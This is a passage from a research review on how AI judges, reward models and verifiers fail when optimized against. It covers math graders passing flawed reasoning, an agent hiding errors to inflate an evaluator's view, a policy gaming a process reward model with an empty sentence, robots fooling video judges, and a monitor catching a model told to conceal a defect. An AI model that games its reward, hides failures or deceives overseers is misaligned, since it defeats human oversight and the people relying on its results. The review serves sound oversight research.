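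AutoRubric-T2I faced a stronger test, because people judged images from a generator trained against it. Thirty people each chose the best of four images for 20 prompts. One image came from the generator trained on the learned rules, one from the untrained generator, and two from generators trained with other rewards. People picked the generator trained on the learned rules 44.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Kao and colleagues report a margin of error of about four percentage points, but with only 20 prompts, the result could shift more than that on a new set. People also considered visual quality along with fit to the prompt, so the vote does not measure arrangement alone.

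Soft-TIFA has the highest agreement with people on ordinary images, but there is no comparable human check of images optimized against it, including GenRevisit's.

### What experts can add

Lin's thesis, *Scalable Oversight Across Generative Visual AI*, argues that using a stronger judge to select images directly improves generation. The best-of-9 results support this for moderate amounts of selection. The thesis also proposes getting better human data for training judges by having experts critique a model's draft rather than write from scratch. Lin applied this method to video descriptions. Together with a precise vocabulary and further training, it enabled a small open model to surpass GPT and Gemini models, though the result does not show how much the critiques contributed.

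Experts can usually correct a draft faster than they can write one, and correcting it directs their time to what the model got wrong. But they may overlook whatever the draft leaves out. For example, if a judge's written assessment of an image doesn't mention position, an expert may not think to check it. It would therefore make sense to have people check arrangement in the top-scoring images before they read the judge's assessment.

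## What does the image case suggest about judging text?

Judges of text have a similar weakness. Many give full marks to a solution that lacks an essential step or has its steps in an impossible order, as long as the final answer is right. Judges are better at detecting a plainly false step. The weakness is milder than CLIP's, and some newer models have much less of it.

### Right answers with broken reasoning

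Suppose that in a class of 24 students, half are reading, a third are playing board games and the rest are doing homework. To find how many are doing homework, a sound solution finds 12 readers and 8 players, adds them to get 20, and subtracts 20 from 24 to get 4. If the subtraction comes first, the solution has the same four lines and the same answer, but it uses the 20 before calculating it.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, made 1,001 flawed solutions of this kind to school and competition mathematics problems. They kept the final answer but shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, deleted a fact from the question that the solution relied on, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3 (flawless). The grading instructions included the shuffled classroom solution as an example of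 a 1.

All nine models gave full marks to at least 90% of sound solutions, but they also gave full marks to many flawed ones. Claude Fable 5 did so for 17% of flawed solutions, Gemini 3.1 Pro for 21%, GPT-5 for 48%, and OpenAI's o1, the oldest of the nine, for 75%. When the final answer was also wrong, no model passed more than 2.6% of solutions. Most models caught circular arguments, many struggled with shuffled steps, and all did poorly with missing steps.

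Process reward models, which score a solution step by step, had the same problem. One seven-billion-parameter model passed 32% of the flawed solutions and caught only 49% of those with a missing step.

Shuffled steps are the closest match to composition in images, but the match is imperfect. A reader can put shuffled steps back in order, whereas a blue cube on a red sphere is the wrong picture. Language models can in effect reorder the steps too, since *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) found that they extract the final answer from reasoning with shuffled lines almost as well as from the original. A grader that reads mainly for the answer therefore has little need for the steps to be in order.

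Missing steps are even less clear-cut, because sound solutions vary in how much they spell out. Sun and colleagues also had 195 people grade solutions to the easier problems, and these graders judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly overall but were close to chance on missing steps. The models' errors on shuffled steps are harder to excuse, because the models had instructions for grading such solutions.

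### Blindness or bias

Sun and colleagues attribute these failures to "answer confirmation bias". The grader often solves the problem itself, finds that the answers match, and then overlooks or excuses the flaws. In one circular solution, the student concluded that a collection of 60 cars and trucks must contain 20 trucks because 20 was the only number that fitted. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation that the student had not written.

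By the definitions in the first section, a judge that looks only at the answer is closer to blind than to biased. It favors right answers, which a judge should reward, and not something unrelated to the request, but it gives sound and unsound reasoning the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates exploits that amplify surface features, such as length and flattery, from those that rely on a judge giving a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score.

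Confident tone does not explain the results either. The circular solutions had the most pompous and confident wording, and graders caught most of them.

To test the effect of the answer directly, Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that four open-weight models had passed and changed the final number by one. Between 50% and 87% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the model. The answer therefore strongly influences the verdict, but the flips do not show that the models would otherwise have noticed the broken reasoning, because a wrong final number is a new error that is easy to catch.

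A simple correction could recover much of the information about arrangement that CLIP's score doesn't use, but the same may not be possible for models that judge written solutions. Sun and colleagues trained linear probes on the internal activations of GPT-oss-20B, one of the four models, to predict whether a solution's reasoning was valid. The probes stayed near chance on flawed solutions that had fooled the model, even when their training data included such solutions. However, the model had already misjudged these cases, and a linear probe might miss information stored in a more complex form.

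### Inserted errors and deleted steps

In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) took 450 solutions in which people had marked every step correct and replaced one step near the middle of each with a plausible one that did not follow from the steps before it. In one experiment, they gave the judge the earlier steps and asked whether the next one followed. In another, they gave it the whole solution and asked it to find the error, if there was one.

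| Judge | One step: errors caught | One step: false alarms | Whole solution: errors detected | Whole solution: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 40.4% |

These judges can detect an invalid step. When they judged whole solutions, their main fault was reporting errors that weren't there, and they identified the exact invalid step in only 56% to 68% of cases.

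The result was different when Mittal and Arike deleted steps from the solutions. After they removed 70% of the middle steps, the judges still gave an average completeness rating of about 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. Some of the deleted steps may have been dispensable, because they were chosen at random, but it is unlikely that most were.

*Correct Is Not Enough*, a 2026 paper, also found that a judge could penalize flawed reasoning. On a scale up to 1, the judge gave an average score of 0.36 to solutions with an arithmetic slip and 0.32 to those with an unsupported jump. An arithmetic slip can also make the final answer wrong, a possibility that Sun and colleagues designed their study to rule out.

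### Grading without the question

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models need the question to judge solutions to it. Four open reward models each picked the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem, first with the question included, then with it removed, and then with an unrelated question in its place. The table gives average accuracy over four benchmarks.

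| Reward model | Candidates | No selection | Right question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama, scores whole solutions | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, scores steps | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Removing the question had little effect on the reward models. Xu and colleagues conclude that these models check whether a solution is consistent with itself rather than whether it solves the problem. A less worrying explanation is that a solution usually repeats the facts it uses, so the judge can often work out the question. But it would still miss a solution that misread the question.

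Giving the judges the wrong question reduced the benefit of selection much more. It removed the entire benefit for both Llama models and about nine tenths of it for the larger Skywork model. Only the smallest model kept about half of its gain, and that gain was originally only two points. Most of these judges therefore react when the question and the solution don't match.

### Testing a judge before optimizing against it

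The image results suggest testing a judge on swapped pairs before using it for selection or training. Such pairs are easy to make for text. *ALEE* (2026), a test for models that turn sentences into vectors, includes pairs that exchange who did what to whom while keeping most of the words. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automatically generates edits that should change a judge's verdict. It also generates harmless edits as a control, like those Khan and colleagues used for images. Failures on harmless edits are also common. In *reWordBench* (2025), swapping neighboring characters lowered one reward model's accuracy at ranking answers from 83% to 66%.

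A good result on such tests doesn't guarantee that a judge is safe to optimize against. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested process reward models on edited solutions, then used such models to train a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. The seven-billion-parameter Qwen reward model did well on the edited solutions in several respects. On a scale from 0 to 1, rewording a solution changed its score by only 0.01 on average, while changing the numbers in the question lowered it by 0.85.

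Within 100 steps of training, the language model learned to get a perfect score from the same judge by answering every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step". The judge scored each solution by its worst step, and a sentence with no mathematics has no wrong steps. The edited solutions had not tested the judge on empty answers.

A smaller Skywork judge failed differently. Its average score for the language model's solutions rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 during training, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, rewording the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics lowered their average score from 0.64 to 0.47. The untrained model had scored 0.25, so 43% of the gain came from style. Yet in the earlier tests, rewording had changed a larger Skywork judge's scores by only 0.02 on average. Training may find unusual phrasing that ordinary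 rewording does not produce.

The trained model had only 1.5 billion parameters and could solve almost none of these problems, so even a perfect judge would have had few correct solutions to reward. The experiment is better evidence that the scores were exploitable than that training with these judges could never improve a model's mathematics. It is also a reason to repeat the tests on outputs from a short trial run of training.

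Swapped versions can also be part of the reward. *CRoS* (2026) describes a method that shuffles the steps of a model's reasoning several times and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. Reasoning earns a higher reward if the answer depends on the order of its steps. This discourages steps that don't contribute to the answer, but an answer can depend on the order of the steps and still be wrong.

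### Splitting a text into claims

Judges of long texts often split them into short factual claims and check each one, much as TIFA splits an image prompt into questions. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* shows that this method can miss errors in the order of events. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) broke 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes into events and had a language model retell the events as though they had happened in a different order. In one example, Mike is violent toward Amy, who then leaves him and goes out with John. The false version puts the evening with John first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

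FActScore, run with GPT-4o mini, checks each claim separately. It scored the true version above the false one 50.5% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. When GPT-4o mini judged the whole text at once, it did so 64.2% of the time. A newer model would probably do better on the whole text, but it could not help the claim-by-claim method. Each claim in the false version is true on its own, so even a perfect fact-checker would accept them all.

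As with images, the remedy is to keep the relation as something to check. Zheng and colleagues' method also checks the order of events, and it outperformed existing claim-by-claim methods by more than 8%. *CLATTER* (2025) splits a sentence about a blue motorcycle parked by some doors into several facts, including that the motorcycle is next to the doors. *TRUST Agents* (2026) adds a logical formula and a list of causal links to the separate claims. These methods depend on a language model listing the right relations. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covered that guarantees a split preserves the truth of the original.

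In mathematics, splitting a judgment into smaller questions can help as long as each question includes the context. In Mittal and Arike's experiments, judges were better at telling good work from bad when asked whether one particular step followed from those before it than when asked about a whole solution. The rate at which they caught errors exceeded their false alarm rate by 65 to 82 percentage points for single steps and by 34 to 54 for whole solutions.

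But false alarms add up when a judge has to check every step. The solutions had a median of 13 steps. If a judge wrongly rejected 10.4% of sound steps, as o4-mini did, and its mistakes were independent, it would reject at least one step in about three quarters of sound 13-step solutions.

### More samples, more judges, more labels

For images, adding candidates or comparisons could not make up for a property the judge did not detect. The text results mostly agree. In Xu and colleagues' tests, when the Llama model that scores whole solutions was given the right question, going from four candidates to eight raised accuracy from 31.8% to 35.2%. When it was given the wrong question, accuracy went from 25.4% to 24.0%.

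Adding judges helps less than their separate error rates suggest. When Mittal and Arike's three judges checked single steps, they all caught the same 79.8% of the inserted errors. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have caught the same 72%, so they tended to miss the same errors. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better judging either. Sun and colleagues found that models used more tokens to grade the flawed solutions than to solve the problems.

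More training data can have the same limitation. Developers often label the steps for a process reward model automatically. A language model continues the solution many times from a given step, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Suppose a solution skips an essential step, but the language model fills the gap and gets the right answer in 95 of 100 attempts. The flawed step then gets a label of 0.95, and running 10,000 attempts would only make that estimate more precise. Sun and colleagues suspect this is one reason process reward models miss such gaps, though they did not test it.

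A better judge does help. Claude Fable 5 accepted far fewer flawed solutions than o1 did, and Sun and colleagues suggest that some developers may already have found ways to train models to evaluate reasoning.

### Judges that listen to arguments

An image generator has few ways to argue for its image, apart from tricks like printing the prompt on it. A language model can explain why its answer is right, and the explanation can mislead the judge or help it.

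Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran an early large comparison of setups in which weak language models judged stronger ones. In consultancy, one strong model argued for an answer, and in debate, two strong models argued for opposite answers. According to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), judges were more accurate with debate than with a single model assigned to argue for a right or wrong answer, and their accuracy rose as the debaters became more capable. In a 2024 study by Akbir Khan and colleagues, however, judges with a single adviser assigned to either side became less accurate as the adviser got stronger, because they agreed with it more often.

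In practice, people usually know which answer the model prefers and expect it to be right. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied this situation with questions that GPT-4 answered correctly 75% of the time. They told the 192 participants, who had little specialist knowledge, that the model was usually but not always right. Half the participants read GPT-4's arguments for both possible answers before talking to it. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a second experiment, participants checked GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

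The same researchers reanalyzed the study by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The reanalysis suggests that people mostly answered what they already knew and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works less well as models surpass their users' knowledge. People may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same link between longer conversations and wrong answers.

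### Criticism from a weaker model

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* proposes that the weak supervisor only point out something to reconsider, such as a missing condition, and that the stronger model then revise its answer. This demands less of the supervisor than deciding whether the answer is right.

In one test, the critic was a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters that solved 40% of 60 AIME problems. After it commented on the answers of a model with eight billion parameters, that model's score rose from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, another pair of models showed a larger gain, from 61.6% to 72.1%.

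The experiment did not include a strong model revising its answers without criticism, so it is hard to tell how much of this the criticism contributed. One comparison suggests that revision alone may account for much of the gain. With 16 attempts per prompt, the strong model produced at least one correct response for 77.8% of the IFEval prompts without criticism and 90.8% with it. The figure was still 88.0% when the researchers deliberately reused a comment that had made an earlier answer worse, where one existed. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the bad comments did cancel the benefit. The figure was 83.3% with them and 83.8% without criticism.

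Counting a success whenever any of 16 attempts is right also leaves out the problem of choosing among them, which still takes a judge. The training method built on these comments needs something else to check the answers too, because it keeps only comments that led to a correct answer.

A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the response people preferred but gave a flawed explanation 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small reward model. *FindTheFlaws* allows the same problem to be tested on harder material. It contains solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on the errors in the flawed ones. One part consists of arguments that correctly call a program right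 or wrong but misidentify its errors, and a judge scored only on its verdicts would not be penalized for accepting them.

### Answers that a program can check

One large advantage of text over images is that a program can check some of it exactly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that developers can compare mathematical answers with known solutions and run code against tests. Developers still depend on learned judges for creative writing and open-ended questions.

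Checking the final answer does not check the reasoning, however. Sun and colleagues suspect that training on final answers teaches models to grade by the answer, although they did not test this. Unchecked reasoning would matter less if correct answers seldom came from unsound reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* found that they very rarely did in mathematics. But Gemini 2.5 Pro checked the reasoning in that study, and models of this kind often miss flaws when the answer is right, so the true rate may be higher.

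Formal methods can go further by checking the logic itself. *SoK* describes VeriFin, a system that translates financial claims into formulas and tests them against company filings with a solver. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the alternatives accepted between 6 and 92. The survey cautions that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the claim states. A solver that checked each sentence about Amy and Mike separately would accept the false version of their story.

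## What does the image case suggest about supervising agents?

In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects by showing people pairs of short video clips and rewarding the behavior that looked closer to success. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The people couldn't judge depth from the view they had.

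An image judge receives the generator's whole output. It may fail to register that the cube is under the sphere, but the picture shows it. An agent's output is a change in the world, such as a saved file or a moved object, and its judge receives only screenshots, video, logs or the agent's own report. The agent's actions partly determine what this evidence shows, so hiding a failure can raise its score. Selecting for high scores can therefore favor hidden failures, whereas in the image case selection doesn't affect the property the judge can't see.

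### Hidden errors and needless proof

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a formal account of this problem. Let $s$ be everything that happens in a run and $G(s)$ its true value. The evaluator sees only $o(s)$, such as a log, and forms a belief $B(s'\mid o(s))$ about what happened. The run's apparent value is then

$$G_{\mathrm{obs}}(s)=\sum_{s'}B(s'\mid o(s))\,G(s')$$

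With enough comparisons from this evaluator, training selects the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average apparent value. Write $J(\pi)$ and $J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)$ for a policy's average true and apparent values, and $E^{+}(\pi)$ and $E^{-}(\pi)$ for the average amounts by which the evaluator overestimates and underestimates its runs. Then

$$J_{\mathrm{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^{+}(\pi)-E^{-}(\pi)$$

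Lang and colleagues define two failures relative to the truly best policy. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better and the evaluator overestimates it more. In overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the agent less, but the agent does worse. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if each state always produces the same observation and training prefers a worse policy to the best one. This follows from the equation, because the chosen policy has a higher $J_{\mathrm{obs}}$ and a lower $J$, so either its $E^{+}$ is higher or its $E^{-}$ is lower.

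The paper's examples involve an agent that installs software while an evaluator reads the log. In the first, the agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1 point, and can try to install CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, with a 50% chance of success. Success adds 10 points, a visible failure subtracts 5, and a failure hidden by suppressing the error message subtracts 6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator thinks there is an equal chance that the agent never tried to install it or that it failed and hid the error.

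In the second example, the agent has installed Python and can try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work, again with a 50% chance of success. Counting only this step, success is worth 5 and failure is worth -1. By default, the log records only errors. A detailed log also records success, but it lowers the value of success to 4 because the user doesn't want to read the extra output. If the log shows nothing for this step, the suspicious evaluator assumes only a 10% chance that the installation succeeded.

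| Example | What the agent does | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | Tries and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| CUDA | Tries and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| CUDA | Doesn't try | 1.0 | −2.0 |
| NumPy | Tries with the default log | 2.0 | −0.25 |
| NumPy | Tries with the detailed log | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| NumPy | Doesn't try | 0 | 0.5 |

In the CUDA example, training teaches the agent to hide errors, which is deceptive inflation. The evaluator values a run with a visible failure at −4 in total. It sees a run with no visible failure as equally likely to be worth 1 or −5, for an average of −2. Honest logging would score higher only if the evaluator were more than five-sixths sure that a run with no visible failure was hiding one.

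In the NumPy example, training selects the detailed log. This is overjustification, because the agent gives up half a point of true value to prove that it did the work. A more trusting evaluator wouldn't solve the problem. If the evaluator were 90% sure that silence meant success, doing nothing would appear to be worth 4.5, and training would select that instead.

A learning algorithm given an exact account of what the evaluator saw and believed did better, finding the best policy in three of four simulated cases. It failed in the CUDA example because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent would have hidden an error, so the feedback cannot fully distinguish the two methods. In practice, nobody knows an evaluator's beliefs so precisely. The model also leaves out agents that simply report success, because its observations depend only on the state of the world.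 But neither failure requires an agent that reasons about its grader, a possibility the next section covers.

### Judges that grade computer use

For agents that operate a web browser or a desktop, the judge is usually a vision-language model that looks at screenshots. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared three such judges with human labels on two sets of web tasks, with 140 and 106 runs. Each cell gives the results for the two sets in that order.

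| Judge | Underlying model | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% |
| WebVoyager | GPT-5.2 | 10%, 28% | 44%, 18% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% |
| WebJudge | GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% |
| Universal Verifier | GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% |

WebVoyager's judge receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer. WebJudge uses the record of actions and a few relevant screenshots, but not the final answer. Rosset and colleagues' Universal Verifier lists the task's requirements and looks for the most relevant screenshots for each one, much as the better image judges ask a separate question about each requirement. The newer model accounts for much of the drop in false acceptances, but it also made WebVoyager's judge and WebJudge reject more successful runs. The Universal Verifier's design reduced false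 acceptances further, though it still rejected about a third of successful runs.

Human labels are less reliable for agent tasks than for images of a cube on a sphere. After reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether a task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure. Rosset and colleagues attribute this to failures the annotators had missed, although some annotators may have deferred to the verifier.

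*OSReward* (2026), a benchmark of human-labeled runs on four platforms, found that judges erred mainly by accepting incomplete tasks, because they relied more on the agent's text than on the screen. *WindowsWorld* (2026) found high agreement between its judge and people, but the judge sometimes accepted a step that looked successful in the record when another window covered the true state. Rosset and colleagues also point to unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. A list of requirements written from the task alone can't anticipate all of these, so their judge searches for them separately.

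Developers already train agents on such verdicts. *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes a typical training run for web agents with 43,200 calls to a GPT-4.1 judge, at a cost of about $545. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) warns that treating verdicts as true can bias learning, and models the judge's errors as noise to correct for them. That approach suits random errors, but it can't separate a real success from a failure that consistently looks like success to the judge.

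### Robots trained on video judges

Robot experiments give clearer evidence of what training does, because a simulator records what really happened. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) started robots with random movements and rewarded them only with a model's estimate of progress from video. Robots reached at least 50% success on 7 of 40 tasks with GPT-5 as the judge, on 5 with Gemini, and on 24 with SOLE-R1, a smaller model the researchers trained to judge progress.

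GPT-5 and Gemini mostly failed by giving high scores to robots that had not done the task. They sometimes mistook a blocked view of an object for a lift, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, so the trick from 2017 still worked on much newer judges. SOLE-R1's failures more often came from scores that were too flat or noisy to learn from. Its training videos included realistic failed attempts, and a version trained without them was much easier to exploit.

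Some of these errors involve how objects are arranged. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a robot that held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly placing it on the towel. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, gave the attempt full marks.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, ran the closest equivalent to the red cube and blue sphere case. They trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using scores from Robometer or RoboReward-8B, two models that score robot videos, and separately using the simulator's record of whether the robot had done the task. In one run, the robot opened the upper drawer instead of the middle one.

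| Reward used in training | Middle drawer opened | Upper drawer opened instead | Correct share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.2% | 14.1% | 55% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 52% |
| RoboReward-8B | 23.1% | 25.7% | 47% |
| Simulator's record | 31.1% | 15.7% | 66% |

Training with Robometer made the robot more likely to open a drawer but no better at choosing the right one. The word-matching judge would have the same effect on images. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successful runs and 0.61 for runs that opened the wrong drawer. The average for all runs was only 0.32, because most runs achieved very little. Under the formula for training with a KL penalty, light optimization makes an outcome more common exactly when its average score is above the overall average, as it was for both kinds of drawer opening.

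Two common checks would have missed the problem. The robot's success rate rose, and Robometer seemed accurate, scoring a success above a failure 85% of the time. But it scored a success above a wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. This weakness was hard to see in the overall figure because that figure also included many runs that achieved little.

In a second task, the robot had to stack a bright red cube and ignore a similar decoy. Robometer's scores were biased toward stacks made with a cube from one position. When the decoy was in that position, training raised the share of runs that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%. In the two setups where the scores favored the right cube, training eliminated wrong stacks.

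Luo and colleagues also ran the drawer policies on a physical robot. It opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials before training, 24.2% after training with Robometer and 10.0% after training with the simulator's record. With 120 trials for each, the gap in error rate between the two rewards could be anywhere from about 4 to 25 percentage points.

### Software tests as a judge

Automated tests, rather than a vision-language model, often check the work of agents that write software. Test results don't depend on reading a screen correctly or trusting an agent's report, but, as with the short Python problems discussed earlier, tests can't detect errors in behavior they don't exercise.

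*SWE-Proof* (2026) measured how often tests miss faulty fixes in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. For each fix that passed all the benchmark's tests, an auditor tried to write new tests that the agent's fix would fail and the developers' own fix would pass. The auditor succeeded for 26.8% of the accepted fixes. Some of these may have differed from the developers' fix in ways that the bug report left open, so the share that was wrong could be lower.

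Earlier studies found lower rates. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a manual analysis in which 12.75% of 251 fixes from an early GPT-4 agent were wrong but passed, and a study of three later systems in which 7.8% of passing fixes were wrong. The newer figure isn't evidence that agents have become worse, because *SWE-Proof* actively searched for differences.

More tests help if they cover the right behavior. *SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes code that the tests never run from code that they run but whose results they check too loosely. To fix the second problem, it creates plausible but wrong fixes that pass the existing tests, then writes tests that reject them. These wrong fixes expose gaps in the tests, just as swapped pairs of images expose gaps in an image judge. A precise statement of what the program must do seems to help even more. In *SWE-Proof*, when agents first wrote their own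 specifications, the audit lowered the pass rate by 27.0 percentage points if the specifications were in structured English and by 0.1 points if they were formal.

Tests can also be too strict, as GenEval's judge is with newer images. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that tests can reject valid alternative solutions. It also cites an inspection of 300 benchmark tasks in which 10% of the bug reports left out necessary information, such as an exact name. An agent that reads only the report would have to guess the missing information.

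### Inspecting the result

A screenshot can show edited text that the agent never saved, so a judge should also inspect stored files and data. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on phone, desktop and scientific software. A judge that saw only the final screenshot accepted 15% to 28% of failed runs. Automatically written scripts that could read the stored data still accepted 17% to 26%, partly because some looked in the wrong place. The VeriCUA method, which explores the software before deciding what to check, accepted 5% to 14%.

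On the phone tasks, Sun and colleagues also compared VeriCUA with a version that could inspect only the screen. Reading stored data raised accuracy from 77.0% to 90.5%, but both versions wrongly accepted 3 of 41 failed runs. Accuracy rose because VeriCUA confirmed real successes that the screen-only version had left undecided, which the study counted as failures. The comparison therefore supports inspecting the result mainly as a way to recognize good work, though stored data can also expose a false success. In one case, an agent had recorded three video clips when the user asked for one, and only VeriCUA detected the extra clips.

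The official programs, whose verdicts were treated as correct, also made mistakes. On the desktop tasks, about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 apparent false acceptances were runs that the official program had wrongly marked as failures.

### Views the agent does not control

OpenAI dealt with the robot hand by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people estimate depth. Luo and colleagues tested a more general remedy. After each run, they copied the simulator's state, put every object that the instruction didn't mention back in its original place, and made new images for Robometer to score. The upper drawer had started partly open, and the new images showed it in that position, so opening it further added little to the score. The average score of wrong-drawer runs fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all runs.

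With this change, training raised the success rate by 14.1 percentage points and wrong-drawer runs by only 1.9, about the same as training with the simulator's record. On the physical robot, wrong-drawer runs fell to 10.8%. Making new images without moving the objects back did not help, so the improvement came from moving them back. This is good evidence that changing the view can improve a judge's accuracy without retraining it, but the method needs a simulator during training.

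For software, VeriCUA investigates an agent's claim that it has finished instead of accepting it as proof. *ProRe* (2025) sends separate agents to examine the live system. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that this makes rewards more precise. The survey also describes SmartSnap, a method that trains the agent to choose which screenshots the judge will see. This reduces the work of judging, but it gives the agent control over what the judge sees, which the robot hand exploited.

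The agent's behavior can also influence the standard a judge applies. Rosset and colleagues found that when a model wrote the grading criteria and scored the run in one step, it tailored the criteria to what the agent had done. The Universal Verifier therefore writes its criteria before it is given the run.

### A check outside training

A rising reward is weak evidence that an agent is improving. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used rewards from a vision-language model to train a simulated robot to assemble a nut. The reward rose throughout training, but the robot never completed the task, and this failure was visible only in the simulator's separate record.

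That record has to distinguish between kinds of failure. In the drawer experiment, even an accurate success rate looked reassuring, and the problem appeared only when Luo and colleagues counted wrong-drawer runs separately. They also propose a check before training, in which a developer runs the untrained agent, labels the wrong-object failures, and compares their average score with that of the runs those failures could replace. If the failures score higher, training will probably make them more common.

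This check correctly predicted the outcome in all nine studies, and seven of those predictions came before training. It took 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for a single round of training, so people could label the videos by hand where no simulator is available. But someone has to think of the failure first, and the check covers only behavior that the untrained agent already shows.

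## How far can the image case stand in for overseeing more capable AI?

The image case is a good model of what happens to a property that a supervisor misses. It is a weaker guide to supervising a system that is better than its supervisor at nearly everything, or one that takes its supervisor into account. Changes to the image experiments could make them a better guide to both situations.

### One missing skill or general inferiority

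In many image experiments, including Riise and colleagues' search with LLaVA-OneVision, the judge is larger than the generator. When such a judge misses one kind of error, a developer can often add a second judge that detects it, as Hong and colleagues did for malformed objects. People supervising a far more capable system might not have that option. They could miss many kinds of error at once, and might not know what to do about the ones they noticed.

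Coffey, Odoi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out Loud*, had language models negotiate over a used car. The seller knew that the transmission was failing and would cost about $6,000 to replace, but had instructions to hide this. A small monitoring model read the seller's private reasoning and warned the buyer about any concealment. Buyers then walked away more often. The warnings made up for what buyers had failed to notice but not for poor negotiating, so the weaker buyers still often accepted bad deals.

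A generally weaker supervisor can still be useful, however. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels and becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured this as the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

$$\mathrm{PGR}=\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak model}}{\text{strong model trained on correct labels}-\text{weak model}}$$

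On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supplied the labels. It recovered nearly 80% when training also rewarded GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers. But strong models usually recovered only about 10% on predicting which chatbot reply people prefer, the task closest to an image judge's job.

Later methods have done much better in some settings. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that two people spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a similar preference task and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then reached 97% in five days. According to Anthropic, the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. Another of the agents' methods recovered 78% in the original setting but produced no clear improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude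 Sonnet 4 with production training systems.

This kind of test can also use images. Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label photographs for a much stronger vision model that had never trained on labels. AlexNet was 56.6% accurate. The stronger model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on correct ones, so it recovered 42% of the gap between 56.6% and 74.9%.

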